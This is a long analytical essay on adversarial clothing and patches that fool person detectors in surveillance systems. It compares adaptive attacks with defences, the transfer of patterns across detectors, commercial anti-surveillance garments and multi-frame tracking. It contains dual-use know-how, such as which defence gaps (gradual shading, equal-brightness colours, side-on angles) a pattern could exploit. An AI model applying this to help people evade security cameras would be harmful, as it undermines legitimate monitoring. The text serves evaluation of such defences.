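When an operator installs a retrained detector, a pattern's designer can mount an adaptive attack by rerunning the old search with the new weights. The computing costs little. In their experiments with YOLOv10, Bayer and colleagues needed about three and a half hours on one consumer graphics card for each patch, or about $3.50 at the $1 per card-hour assumed earlier.

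### Tests on old patterns

An adversarial pattern is optimized to exploit the weaknesses of one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so the old pattern may stop working even if the new detector has other weaknesses that are just as bad. Testing the new detector on the old pattern doesn't reveal those other weaknesses.

Recomputing a pattern against the retrained detector can make it far more effective. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (October 2025), researchers dressed a digital figure in a texture computed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN. A version of the detector trained on faint adversarial noise still had an AP of 63%. When they recomputed the texture against this version using the same method, the detector's AP fell to 6%.

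Defences that filter the image can also look strong because the search for a pattern fails. To escape a filter that blacks out suspicious areas, the search program has to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. A small change usually doesn't alter which area the filter blacks out, so the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the pattern. Attackers can get around this by running the image through the filter as normal, then working backwards from the result as though the filter had left the image unchanged. The resulting directions are only roughly right, but they are often good enough.

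Zhang and colleagues attacked SAC and Jedi in this way. They credit the technique to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which concerned image classifiers. In that paper and in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, defences that had looked strong in their designers' own tests failed against attacks tailored to them.

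Zhang and colleagues' results for LGS, a filter that dampens sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, show the same problem with clothing. On videos of real AdvCaT clothes, whose pattern the designers had computed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the detector with LGS had an AP of 99%. In a digital test with the pattern recomputed against LGS, the AP was 4%. Printing and filming probably account for part of this gap, but an operator who relied only on the video results would have bought a filter that gives little protection against a recomputed pattern.

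### A patch half as wide again

Designers have mostly tested their defences on patches of one standard size. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* first examines how a defence called FNC performs as the patch gets larger.

A detector represents each part of an image as a list of numbers, and these numbers tend to be unusually large where there is an adversarial patch. FNC limits how large they can get. The method does not depend on the size of the patch.

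The researchers used patches of the kind that Thys and colleagues designed. With the patch at its standard size, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37% without a defence and at least 53% with FNC, even when the researchers computed the patch against FNC. They then enlarged the patch in steps until its sides were 1.5 times as long. For a person in a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, that raises the patch's share of the box from 10% to 22.5%.

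The AP with FNC stayed above 60% against large patches computed for the ordinary detector, but fell quickly against large patches computed for FNC. FNC gave no significant protection against the largest of these. A test with only the old patterns would therefore have missed the failure.

All the patches had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, whatever their size on the person, so greater coverage must have been enough for the larger ones to defeat FNC. A shirt and trousers cover much more of a person than the largest of these patches.

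### One outfit against nine defences

The researchers then computed textures for a whole outfit. They used the simulated body from the AdvCaT project but dropped its camouflage rules, so any point on the cloth could be any colour. They penalised roughness as usual. They also shifted the texture slightly at random during the search, because a print never sits in exactly the same place on two people.

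They tested nine defences. Only one used adversarial training, and it was the faint-noise version of Faster R-CNN that Li, Chen and Hu had released. SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard look for patches, while LGS and IDBD dampen or remove areas with suspicious detail. FNC and APE limit unusually strong signals inside the network. UDF surrounds the image with a frame of pixels computed to counteract patches.

In digital tests, the ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AP of 89% for a figure in clothes of random colours and 0.03% for one in the adversarial texture. Seven of the nine defences had an AP of 5.3% or less against the same texture, although the researchers had computed it without accounting for those defences. Only FNC and adversarial training required an adaptive attack, which lowered their AP to 0.9% and 6% respectively.

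SAC also cut the AP for people in harmless clothes with random colours from 89% to 48%, presumably because it blacked out much of the cloth. This supports the concern that a patch finder may react to ordinary loud prints.

For the test on real clothes, the researchers had four textures printed and tailored into shirts and trousers. They computed one against the ordinary detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, one against FNC and one against all three together. Two actors between 178 and 188 cm tall turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the attack success rates at a confidence threshold of 0.5, counting only detections with an overlap of more than half.

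| Detector | Outfit for the ordinary detector | Outfit for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit for FNC | Outfit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| With FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| With LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| With IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
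| With SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| With APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| With UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| With Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| With NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

Adversarial training cut the first outfit's success rate from 96.09% to 5.47%, but a new outfit computed against the retrained detector succeeded in 76.56% of frames. An operator who tested the retrained detector only on the first outfit would expect it to miss the wearer in about one frame in 18, when a new outfit could raise that to about three in four.

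The new outfit was less effective against some of the other systems, with 68% against the ordinary detector and 47% against FNC. A wearer who doesn't know which detector is running would do better with the outfit computed against all three. That outfit lost no effectiveness against the ordinary detector, and its lowest rate against any of the nine defences was 64.84%, against adversarial training.

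The search didn't use seven of those defences, but all seven were add-ons to the same ordinary Faster R-CNN, which it did use. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that one outfit can defeat unfamiliar systems. SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same figures as the ordinary detector for all four outfits, so they probably made no meaningful difference. The experiment doesn't show how the outfit would do against a detector with different weights and a different design.

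The sample was small. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each outfit had 128 frames and that 5.47% was seven of them. The researchers give no rate for ordinary clothes on these videos. This omission matters most for UDF, which had already lowered the AP for random colours to 73% in the digital test. The overlap rule also favours the wearer, as it did in the AdvTexture tests. None of these problems could plausibly explain the jump from 5% to 77%, since the detector and the rule were the same for both outfits.

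The real clothes also changed the ranking of the defences. Against the outfit designed for all three detectors, Jedi had the highest AP in the digital test, at 17%, but came fifth of nine on video. The researchers blame the digital figure's limited realism. LGS and IDBD, by contrast, did better on video than in the digital test. Against the texture designed for the ordinary detector, both had a digital AP below 2% but missed the wearer in only about a quarter of video frames. Jedi's result is a reason to doubt Li and colleagues' view that digital tests are sufficient, at least for filters that react to fine detail.

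### Angle and distance

These rates are averages over a full turn at 4 metres. When the wearer of the outfit designed against all three detectors faced the camera, the attack's success rate was above 80% against every defence. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on. The outfit is therefore weakest from the side, like the AdvTexture T-shirt, although it also covers the legs.

In another test, the wearer walked towards the camera and then away from it. The ordinary detector missed the wearer in 99% of frames on average. LGS and UDF did much better beyond about 6 metres, while Jedi and IDBD did better at close range.

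The pattern should be harder to see from farther away, and averaged over all angles, greater distance did help every defence except Jedi and adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the adversarially trained detector does worse at a distance because it is worse at finding small objects in general, which fits its results for small objects in ordinary photographs. No defence brought the attack's success rate below 20% at any distance.

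An operator with a camera in a corridor could apply some of these results by adding a second camera at a right angle, which would see the wearer side-on while the first sees the front. The researchers didn't test this, and their single-frame figures don't show how often both cameras would miss the same person.

### Why the same detector did better against other clothes

The AP of 6% seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results in the PBCAT paper, where the same kind of detector, trained on faint noise, had an AP of 30% or 40% against adaptive clothing attacks. The table compares the figures.

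| AP after training on faint noise | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Free texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 30.5% | 39.6% | 6.0% |
| FCOS | 30.1% | 17.7% | 5.2% |

Several possible explanations don't work. Both projects used trained detectors released by Li, Chen and Hu, counted a detection as correct at the same overlap, dressed a digital figure in the clothes and used the same collection of backgrounds. Image size can't be the reason either. The free texture project shrank the images to 416 by 416 pixels, but so did Zhang and colleagues, who measured 29% and 40% when they repeated the two older attacks on Faster R-CNN.

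The clearest remaining difference is how much the program could change. AdvTexture has to repeat a block, and AdvCaT is limited to camouflage. As an invented example, suppose a piece of cloth has 100 by 100 pixels. A free texture has 30,000 values to adjust, one for each of three colours in every pixel. A camouflage built from 200 movable points has only 400 values, two coordinates for each point.

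An attack can be strong despite limits like these. *AdvTiles* is also limited to camouflage, yet it hid a digital figure from an ordinary YOLOv5 in 97.5% of images. AdvTexture and AdvCaT both reduced the AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN to almost zero. An ordinary detector seems to have so many weaknesses that a program can find a camouflage pattern that exploits one. Adversarial training removes many of these weaknesses, and perhaps few of the rest can be exploited by a pattern that looks like camouflage or has been cut up and repeated.

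This probably explains most of the gap for both Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Loosening AdvCaT's rules step by step against the trained detector, while keeping all other search settings the same, would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this. Li and colleagues also report a counterexample. After the same kind of training, DN-DETR had an AP of almost zero even against the two restricted textures.

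PBCAT raised the AP of Faster R-CNN against the two restricted textures to 60% and 56%, but there appears to be no published test of PBCAT against a free texture. Three researchers worked on both PBCAT and the free texture, so they should be able to run one. If the free texture lowered PBCAT's AP in the same proportion as it did for the detector trained on faint noise, PBCAT's AP would be roughly 9% to 12%. It could do considerably better, because PBCAT also trains on strong changes in small areas. Until someone runs the test, an operator should treat 60% and 56% as results against restricted clothing only, because a wearer who doesn't mind looking conspicuous has no reason to accept the restrictions.

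### Blurring whatever has too much contrast

Zhang and colleagues designed their spectral-decomposition defence, published in April 2026, with adaptive attacks in mind. It combines a filter, which blurs high-contrast areas, with a detector trained on faint noise.

The filter first turns the image grey and divides it into blocks of four pixels. Call the brightness of the top two pixels a and b and of the bottom two c and d, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter computes three contrasts, from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals:

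(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2, (a + d − b − c)/2

The filter combines these contrasts into one number and averages that number with those of the neighbouring blocks. If the average is above 0.17, it blurs the block. In an area with vertical stripes of brightness 0.2 and 0.8, the left-to-right contrast is 0.6, so the filter blurs it. To find coarser patterns, the filter replaces each block with a single value, (a + b + c + d)/2, and repeats the calculation with the threshold doubled.

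A large blotch on a distant coat can be the same size in pixels as the head of someone further away, so a filter that blurs out the blotch may also blur out the person. To avoid this, the program runs the detector on four versions of each image, with zero, one, two and three layers of the filter. It keeps the boxes from every version, so the wearer escapes detection only if the detector misses them in all four. This takes 57 milliseconds per image instead of 23 on an RTX 3080, which still allows about 17 frames a second.

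Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on this defence, using the patch from Thys and colleagues. The first optimised the pattern directly against the filter and the detector together. The second added a penalty for contrast, and the third kept the whole pattern's brightness within a range too narrow to trigger the filter.

| AP under adaptive attack | Filter with ordinary detector | Filter with adversarially trained detector |
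|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 72% | 90% |
| Penalty for contrast | 72% | 88% |
| Narrow range of brightness | 59% | 93% |

The narrow range worked best against the ordinary detector and worst against the trained one. The designers meant the two parts to compensate for each other in this way.

The same combination had an AP of 70% against AdvTexture and 55% against AdvCaT, compared with 29% and 40% for the trained detector alone. It also raised the AP from 10% to 62% against a patch of the kind Xu and colleagues put on a T-shirt. The filter was much less useful against clothing when followed by an ordinary detector, with an AP of 16% against AdvTexture and 5% against AdvCaT.

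The results varied between detectors. For YOLOv8, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual backbone with a ResNet-50 because adversarial training had reduced the original's accuracy on clean images too much. Even so, the AP on ordinary pedestrian photographs was only 66% before they added the filter. They report that their defence outperformed earlier ones by 10 points with YOLOv8, but that is its lead over adversarial training alone. LGS combined with adversarial training averaged 53% in their results, less than five points behind their defence's 58%.

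For their test on real clothes, they used existing videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, 192 frames for each, and their defence had an AP of 100% on both. Adversarial training without the filter already had 99% and 100%, so the filter could add almost nothing. The designers of those clothes had also computed the patterns against an ordinary detector, so the videos don't test the filter against clothes made to get past it.

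The argument that the two parts cover everything also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the contrast in layer i can't change by more than 2^i × ε. They conclude that any pattern with low contrast must be a small change to the pixels, and that the trained detector can therefore handle it. But this conclusion relies on the converse of what they proved, which doesn't follow. Repainting a black shirt white changes every pixel on it as much as possible, but the contrast within the cloth stays at zero.

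A plain white shirt doesn't trigger the filter, but it doesn't hide anyone either. The filter also ignores gradual shading. If the brightness rises by 0.04 from each pixel to the next, the contrasts in the three layers are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, which are all below the thresholds of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68. The cloth can go from black to white in 25 pixels without triggering the filter. Because the filter works in greyscale, it also can't detect a boundary between a red and a green of equal brightness.

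A pattern made of soft shading or equally bright colours might fool the trained detector. The attack with the penalty for contrast could in principle have found one, but it didn't get the AP below 88% with a patch. A search designed to find such patterns over a whole outfit would be a harder test.

The free texture from October 2025 would be another test of the defence. Zhang and colleagues didn't use it, and they write that no unconstrained texture attack exists, although three of them had worked on one six months earlier. A free texture computed against the trained detector alone may have strong contrast, in which case the filter would blur it. The defence could therefore do well, but the published results don't show whether it would.

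### Guarantees and the size of the pattern

Certified defences are meant to end the cycle of new patterns and retraining. Their designers prove that, for a given person in a given image, no pattern within certain limits can prevent the system from responding. The proof includes patterns that nobody has computed yet, so searching again within those limits won't find one that works. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker provide this kind of guarantee for patches.

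ObjectSeeker draws straight lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side, runs the detector, and then does the same with the other side. Suppose a wearer has a print on the chest. One of the lines runs just below the print. When ObjectSeeker blacks out everything above that line, the waist and legs remain, and those pixels are the same whatever the print looks like. If the detector can find a person from the waist and legs, no print in that place can hide the wearer.

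DetectorGuard checks the ordinary detector with a second network, each part of which looks at only a small window of the image, so a patch can affect only the windows it touches. If enough of the other windows indicate an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 windows cover a person and the check needs 8 of them to indicate an object. If a printed patch touches 5 windows and at least 8 of the other 15 indicate an object, DetectorGuard raises the alarm whatever the patch does to those 5.

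Both proofs need part of the person to be outside the designer's control. A shirt and trousers might touch 18 of the 20 windows, and the other two can't supply the 8 votes the guarantee needs. With ObjectSeeker, a line that leaves the whole outfit on the blacked-out side also removes everything from the collar to the ankles, so the guarantee holds only if the detector can recognise a person from the head or the feet alone. A hat or a long coat in the same pattern would remove that possibility too.

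Raising the size limit in the proof doesn't help, because the system can certify fewer people as the area the designer may control grows. Once that area includes nearly everything visible of a person, no unaffected evidence is left to base a proof on. The outfit may still fail to fool the system in practice, but the operator has to go back to testing patterns one by one.

Other certified methods cover the whole image, but only against faint changes. These smoothing methods add random noise to many copies of an image and combine the detector's outputs, so a change much weaker than the noise can't alter the result. Li and colleagues rule out certified defences because they work only for tiny changes and take too long to run. The works they cite use smoothing, so their objection doesn't apply directly to DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker. It does apply to smoothing as a defence against adversarial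 clothing, since a printed shirt can change the pixels it covers from black to white.

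## What the wearer does not know about the system

The adaptive attacks described so far relied on full access to the detector. Someone who walks past a camera usually doesn't know which detector it runs, what threshold the operator chose or when the supplier last changed the software. A designer without any access to the detector has to compute the pattern against another model and hope that it transfers.

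Sometimes a designer can obtain the real model. If the detector runs inside the camera, anyone can buy the same camera and try to copy the weights from its memory. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on a hobbyist blog, the clothing project noRecognition tests its patterns on a person detector extracted this way from a commercial surveillance camera. Copying the weights gives white-box access to one version of one product, but it doesn't help against a system that analyses video on the supplier's servers.

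### Why patterns transfer at all

When Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 from a new random start, their old patch worked on the new copy just as well as on the original. The weakness must have come from what the two copies had in common, presumably the network's design and the training photographs. Detectors of different designs have less in common, but they often still learn from the same photographs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 detectors, all trained on COCO.

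Suppose detector A recognises people by the outline of the shoulders and the folds in their clothes, and detector B by the same outline and the legs. A pattern that disguises the folds lowers only A's score, while one that breaks up the outline lowers both. A program that tests patterns only against A could settle on either, but if it has to lower both scores, disguising the folds is not enough.

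An ensemble attack searches for a pattern against several detectors at once. The program averages the scores over detectors, just as it averages them over creases and postures. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) found that patterns computed this way hid people from detectors not used in the search more often than patterns computed against a single detector did. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* also used an ensemble attack, computing an outfit against three detectors.

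Bill Swearingen, the security researcher behind noRecognition, says in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he has beaten every model he has tested. But a pattern that beats one model often fails on the others, and he is still looking for a pattern that works on many.

Transfer can also fail because the operator has hardened the detector. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT training against two patches taken from attacks on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The training raised average precision from 31.7% to 90.9% against one patch and from 54.4% to 86.3% against the other.

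### Finished patterns against 48 detectors

PADetBench is the broadest test of how patterns perform against detectors their designers may never have seen. Lian and colleagues put finished patterns from 23 attacks on people, cars and traffic signs in CARLA, a driving simulator. For each attack they rendered thousands of images, combining ten kinds of weather with eight directions, two camera elevations, five distances and three locations.

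In this study, the attack success rate is the relative fall in recall, which is the share of people the detector finds. If a detector finds 90% of people in ordinary clothes and 72% of people in patterned ones, the rate is 1 − 72/90, or 20%. The definition used for most of the garments so far would give 28%, because it also counts people the detector would have missed anyway.

For people, most attacks stayed below 20%, and AdvTexture did best. Attacks on cars were much stronger, and some exceeded 70%. Lian and colleagues suggest that designers of car patterns usually work with a three-dimensional model, while most patterns for people start as flat patches.

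The detectors differed widely in how well they resisted adversarial patterns. Among those that find and classify objects in a single stage, the most resistant were the YOLO models (versions 5 to 8 and a variant called YOLOX), RTMDet, and a detector with an EfficientNet backbone. Among the transformer-based ones, DDQ stood out. None of these had been trained to resist such patterns. The most accurate detectors weren't necessarily the most robust, so an operator who chooses a detector for its accuracy can't count on it being robust.

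It isn't clear what makes these models more resistant. Long training might help, since the YOLO models and RTMDet went through COCO 300 to 500 times. But DDQ went through it only 12 times, while DETR, an older transformer-based detector that isn't among the more resistant models, did so 150 times. The backbone may matter more, since RetinaNet is among the more resistant models with an EfficientNet backbone but not with a more common one.

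Several features of the test make the clothing look weaker than it might be:

- At least one of the attacks on people, AdvPattern, targets software that matches a person across cameras, so there was little reason to expect it to hide anyone from a detector.
- The images include fog, snow, night and long distances. When Lian and colleagues left these out in a separate test with YOLOv7, several attacks became clearly more effective. A wearer can't choose the weather, though, so the harder test is probably the more realistic one.
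- None of the attacks was recomputed for the 48 detectors. Newer YOLO models resisted patterns that designers had mostly computed against older software, but *AdvTiles*, a newer attack from 2026, reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

The results therefore support the claim that newer models often do better against old patterns, but they don't show that newer models are harder to attack.

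### A patch designed to transfer

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, which attacks three parts of a detector at once. One term in its objective lowers the confidence scores, and another moves the boxes away from the person. The third discourages groups of overlapping high-scoring boxes, to interfere with the filter that removes duplicates. The idea is that accurate boxes can still help the system recover if a pattern attacks only the scores.

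Yan and colleagues computed a patch against each of eight detectors and tested it on all eight. The headings of their table conflict with their text on which detector a patch was computed against and which it was tested on. If the headings are right, a patch computed against YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with an AP of 1%, while the patch computed against Faster R-CNN itself leaves it with 28%, which is hard to believe. If the text is right, YOLOv2 is easy to fool with any of the patches, which fits earlier experiments. The figures below follow the text and come from the tests on INRIA's pedestrian photographs.

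| AP with the patch | Tested on YOLOv2 | Tested on YOLOv8 | Tested on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed against YOLOv2 | 0.9% | 12.4% | 44.3% |
| Computed against YOLOv8 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 34.9% |
| Computed against Faster R-CNN | 1.2% | 20.7% | 28.4% |

A patch computed for a different detector usually worked less well than one computed for the target, but it still greatly reduced detection accuracy. No combination left the average precision above 45%. The patches transferred between detectors much better than Wu and colleagues or Thys and colleagues found.

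I would be an overstatement to conclude from this that TriPatch transfers better than its rivals.

The comparison with five earlier attacks tests each patch only on the detector it was computed against, so it does not measure how well the patches transfer to other detectors. Yan and colleagues also give no result for a plain or random patch, which would show how much of the drop in detection comes from covering part of the body.

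The printed patch, a square 24 cm wide, reportedly had high success rates, but only at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres and within 30 degrees of the front. Few surveillance cameras are that close. The contrast with PADetBench suggests that angle, distance and weather may reduce a pattern's effect as much as a change of detector does.

### A new model can do the work of retraining

Suppliers replace detectors for reasons unrelated to clothing, such as speed, accuracy or the price of a chip. The new detector may not share the weaknesses that an old pattern exploits, so the pattern can stop working just as if the supplier had retrained the detector on it, as happened with CV Dazzle. The supplier doesn't need to collect patterns or even know that they exist.

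However, the replacement has to differ enough from the old model. The fresh copy of YOLOv2 did not help the operator. A new model may also have worse weaknesses, which a designer could exploit with a new pattern. But the designer first has to find out that the model has changed, and the wearer then has to buy another garment.

Old software can also stay in use for a long time. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב* notes that updating millions of installed cameras is complicated and expensive. One update can cover every connected camera when the detector runs on a server, but if it runs inside each camera and the owner never installs updates, a pattern could keep working for years.

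### No feedback in the street

A designer who can see a detector's scores can improve a pattern without knowing the detector's weights, by making small changes and keeping those that lower the score. If a change lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.88, the detector still finds the wearer, but the designer knows that the change helped. Someone who can see only whether an alarm went off can't tell that it helped, and a passer-by usually can't see even the alarm.

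A test on a car shows how useful the feedback is. Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in a noRecognition pattern and tested it against a camera from Flock Safety, a US supplier of number-plate readers. They could read the camera's confidence score, which was above 90% for the unwrapped car (Carscoops, 2026). Swearingen said that the camera saves a photo only if the score is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team then covered the windows as well, and the camera didn't trigger.

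Without the score, they might have driven away after the first attempt believing it had worked. A wearer in a station hall never sees a score. If nothing happens, the pattern may have worked, or the system may have recorded the wearer without anyone reacting.

A wearer can get some feedback by buying a camera, as the Mozilla Foundation reviewer did, but this shows only how well the garment works against that camera.

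The operator has better evidence than the wearer but may not notice it. TechSpot points out that noRecognition's pattern doesn't stop a camera from recording, so every successful evasion leaves footage of the pattern on real cloth, under the operator's own camera angles and lighting. Once someone notices the failure, the operator can use these frames as training material, and they are better for this than photographs with patterns pasted on.

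An operator can take a while to notice that adversarial clothing is working, because a missed person raises no alarm. If ten of a station's 100,000 daily visitors wear it, a guard who checks 1,000 randomly chosen visitors a day will come across a wearer about once every ten days. The operator could instead run a second detector of a different design over stored footage and look at the people only one of the detectors found. The second detector could be slow, since it wouldn't have to keep up with live video. The wearer has no comparable way to review past outings.

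### Garments on sale in 2026

Cap_able tests its knitwear on YOLO, and the company says some versions of YOLO have mistaken its designs for animals or small figures, according to Digital Trends. A hoodie costs €620. Urban Privacy, a Leipzig brand that Yaacov (2026) profiles in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, sells T-shirts from €35. Its Faception prints scatter fake faces across the cloth to distract face-recognition software. Digital Trends does not name any software on which Urban Privacy has tested them.

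noRecognition gives more detail. Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests on 11 models, which hamradio.my lists as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. The blog reports that full-coverage patterns hid people from the detector taken from a commercial camera in 148 of 240 digital tests, or 61.7%. It describes two sensible precautions. The tests use people who weren't in the images used for the search, and they compare each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size. But the blog doesn't give the black garment's result for this detector, so some of the 61.7% may come from covering the body.

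Millions of tests on the same 11 models are also weak evidence of how a pattern would do against a twelfth. The search uses these models to choose its patterns, so they are no longer an independent test. The Flock camera test was closer to independent, and in it the pattern failed when it was only on the bodywork. That test used a car, though, so it doesn't show how the clothes would do.

Independent testing is scarce. Jennifer Bell, a senior lecturer at the Nottingham School of Art & Design, says in ShinyShiny's *Rise of 'AI camouflage'* (2026) that "none of these products are tried and tested". The Mozilla Foundation's small test is a partial exception, but the review lists Cap_able among the brands tested without giving a result for its garments. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that noRecognition had no independent audit and had not published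 its raw logs.

Academic tests have gaps too. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) quotes researchers who found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the clothes were worn. One of the 2025 experiments used two actors of similar build, so it can't show whether an outfit works on a child or under an open jacket.

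Not knowing the system matters most for people who would take a risk because of the garment. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) notes that advocates who wanted to use such techniques in high-risk situations had contacted several of its researchers. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier worries that the clothes are mostly "security theater" and doesn't want people to rely on them by mistake. He adds that even a tested garment could stop working with the next version of the software.

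The designers make more modest claims than headline writers do. Rachele Didero of Cap_able mainly wants to start a debate about surveillance, according to ShinyShiny. Daniel Preuß of Urban Privacy says in Assodigitale's *La moda dei vestiti “anti-sorveglianza” per confondere il riconoscimento facciale* that no design can guarantee invisibility. A sweater works as protest if other people notice it, whether or not it fools the camera, but that attention makes it a poor choice for someone who needs to go unnoticed.

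### Keeping the pattern secret

An operator can train a detector on any pattern a designer publishes, so Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet. He also makes each type of garment in runs of 50 and generates a separate pattern for each buyer, so an operator who obtains one sweatshirt doesn't have the pattern on the next.

This probably helps against an operator who retrains only on known patterns, but how much depends on how different the patterns are. Ji and colleagues found that patches computed against the same model resembled each other, and Zheng and colleagues found that retraining on some designs also improved detection with others. If one search method produces all of noRecognition's patterns, retraining on a few dozen samples may give a detector much of what it needs to recognise the rest.

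An operator can also train a detector without samples, because in adversarial training the program computes its own patterns. hamradio.my describes the noRecognition project as open-source. If the published code includes the search program, an operator could use it to generate as many similar patterns as the training requires.

Secrecy has two disadvantages for the wearer. Outsiders can't test patterns they don't have, so buyers have to trust the maker's figures for the strongest ones. And a pattern that only one person owns can identify that person, while a shared pattern would leave some doubt about who was wearing it. If one camera misses the wearer but another system or a guard notices the sweatshirt, the operator can search for the same pattern in other footage. Carscoops makes a similar point about the Yaris, which would be easy to pick out among a million other cars.

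The small number of buyers may protect the patterns better than secrecy does. An operator has little reason to retrain a detector because of a few hundred garments. That protection would disappear if the clothes became popular.

### Bans

Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, which doesn't currently make adversarial clothing, suggests that such clothing could be banned if it worked. A government could impose a ban without changing the software, whichever detector a camera runs, and a police officer can recognise a loud pattern by eye. A ban would be harder to enforce against a design that looks like ordinary camouflage, because the law would have to define the pattern by its effect on software.

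Existing rules can prohibit some uses of adversarial patterns. According to Centrum.cz, Czech law doesn't directly prohibit covering a car's bodywork with one, but the owner has to register a change of colour within ten days. The front side windows must let through at least 70% of the light, so a driver there couldn't legally cover them to evade the camera.

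## Many frames and several sensors

An operator can also gain without changing the detector, by using more of the footage. Most success rates for adversarial clothing are per frame, but someone crossing a station hall appears in hundreds of frames, and the operator may need to detect them in only one or a few.

Suppose a garment hides the wearer in 80% of frames and every frame is an independent trial. The chance that the detector misses the wearer in all 10 of 10 frames is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Over 30 frames, about a second of video, it is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. The garment would have to work in 97.7% of frames to give the wearer an even chance of going undetected for that second.

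### Neighbouring frames fail together

Consecutive frames are not independent, because the wearer's posture, the creases in the clothing and the viewing angle hardly change between them. A pattern that works in one frame therefore usually works in the next. It tends to fail when something changes, for example when the wearer turns side-on, which is the weakest angle for most full outfits.

Zhou and colleagues filmed people in real adversarial clothes in clips of about 180 frames, or three seconds. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames on average, and in every frame of 39.6% of clips. If the frames had been independent, it would have missed every frame in fewer than one clip in 100 billion. Six independent frames would give about the same result as the real clips, since 0.862⁶ is 41%.

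The operator still benefits from the extra frames. In the other 60% of clips, the detector found the wearer in about 41 frames on average, though a few of these clips may have had no detections because the rule for a whole clip was stricter than the rule for a frame. A 15-second walk is as long as five clips, so if the clips were independent, the wearer would stay hidden throughout about 1% of such walks. Someone who keeps facing the same way might stay hidden more often.

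### What a tracker changes

If a system checks 10 frames a second, finds a false box in one frame in 1,000, and raises an alarm at every detection, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Trackers therefore often require several detections before they report a person. The exact rule matters a great deal, as the table shows for the earlier example of 30 independent frames with 80% success in each.

| What the tracker needs | Chance that it never reports the wearer |
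|---|---|
| One detection | 0.1% |
| Any three detections | 4% |
| Three detections in a row | 83% |

The similarity of neighbouring frames helps the operator under the last rule, even though the rule appears to favour the wearer. Similar frames tend to produce consecutive detections, and six consecutive detections always include three in a row, while six scattered over 30 frames may not.

Once a tracker has started following someone, it also tolerates gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker for self-driving cars that drops an object only after 60 missed frames, or two seconds. The paper calculates that a pattern would need a success rate above 98.3% (59 frames out of 60) to make the tracker lose the object. This understates the difficulty, because if frames were independent, a pattern with that rate would fool the detector for 60 frames in a row only about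 36% of the time.

Attacks can also target the tracker. In the same experiments, an attack that misled the tracker's prediction of where an object would go next had to work in only two or three consecutive frames on average. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack that needs no pattern, in which a pedestrian walks in a way that leads the tracker to give them someone else's identity. The real-world tests were only a proof of concept. According to the paper, adjusting a tracker to resist such walks could make it confuse ordinary pedestrians more often.

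### Clothing computed for a whole walk

Zhou and colleagues designed their clothes for video. They started from product photographs of a shirt, trousers and a hat, and reduced each to six printable colours. The program then adjusted the pattern by moving points, as it did for AdvCaT. A digital man walked through a cycle of 109 frames while a cloth simulator moved his clothes, using fabrics that ranged from light and soft to heavy and stiff.

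For each walk, the program minimises

Σ wₜ · sₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(2sₜ)

Here sₜ is the detector's score for the wearer in frame t, and wₜ is the weight of that frame. A frame with a score of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of a frame with a score of 0.1. The search therefore concentrates on the frames where the wearer is most likely to be detected. In a plain average, many low scores could mask a few high ones.

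To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhou and colleagues also made clothes with one part left out at a time.

| Real clothes | Frames missed | Clips missed throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
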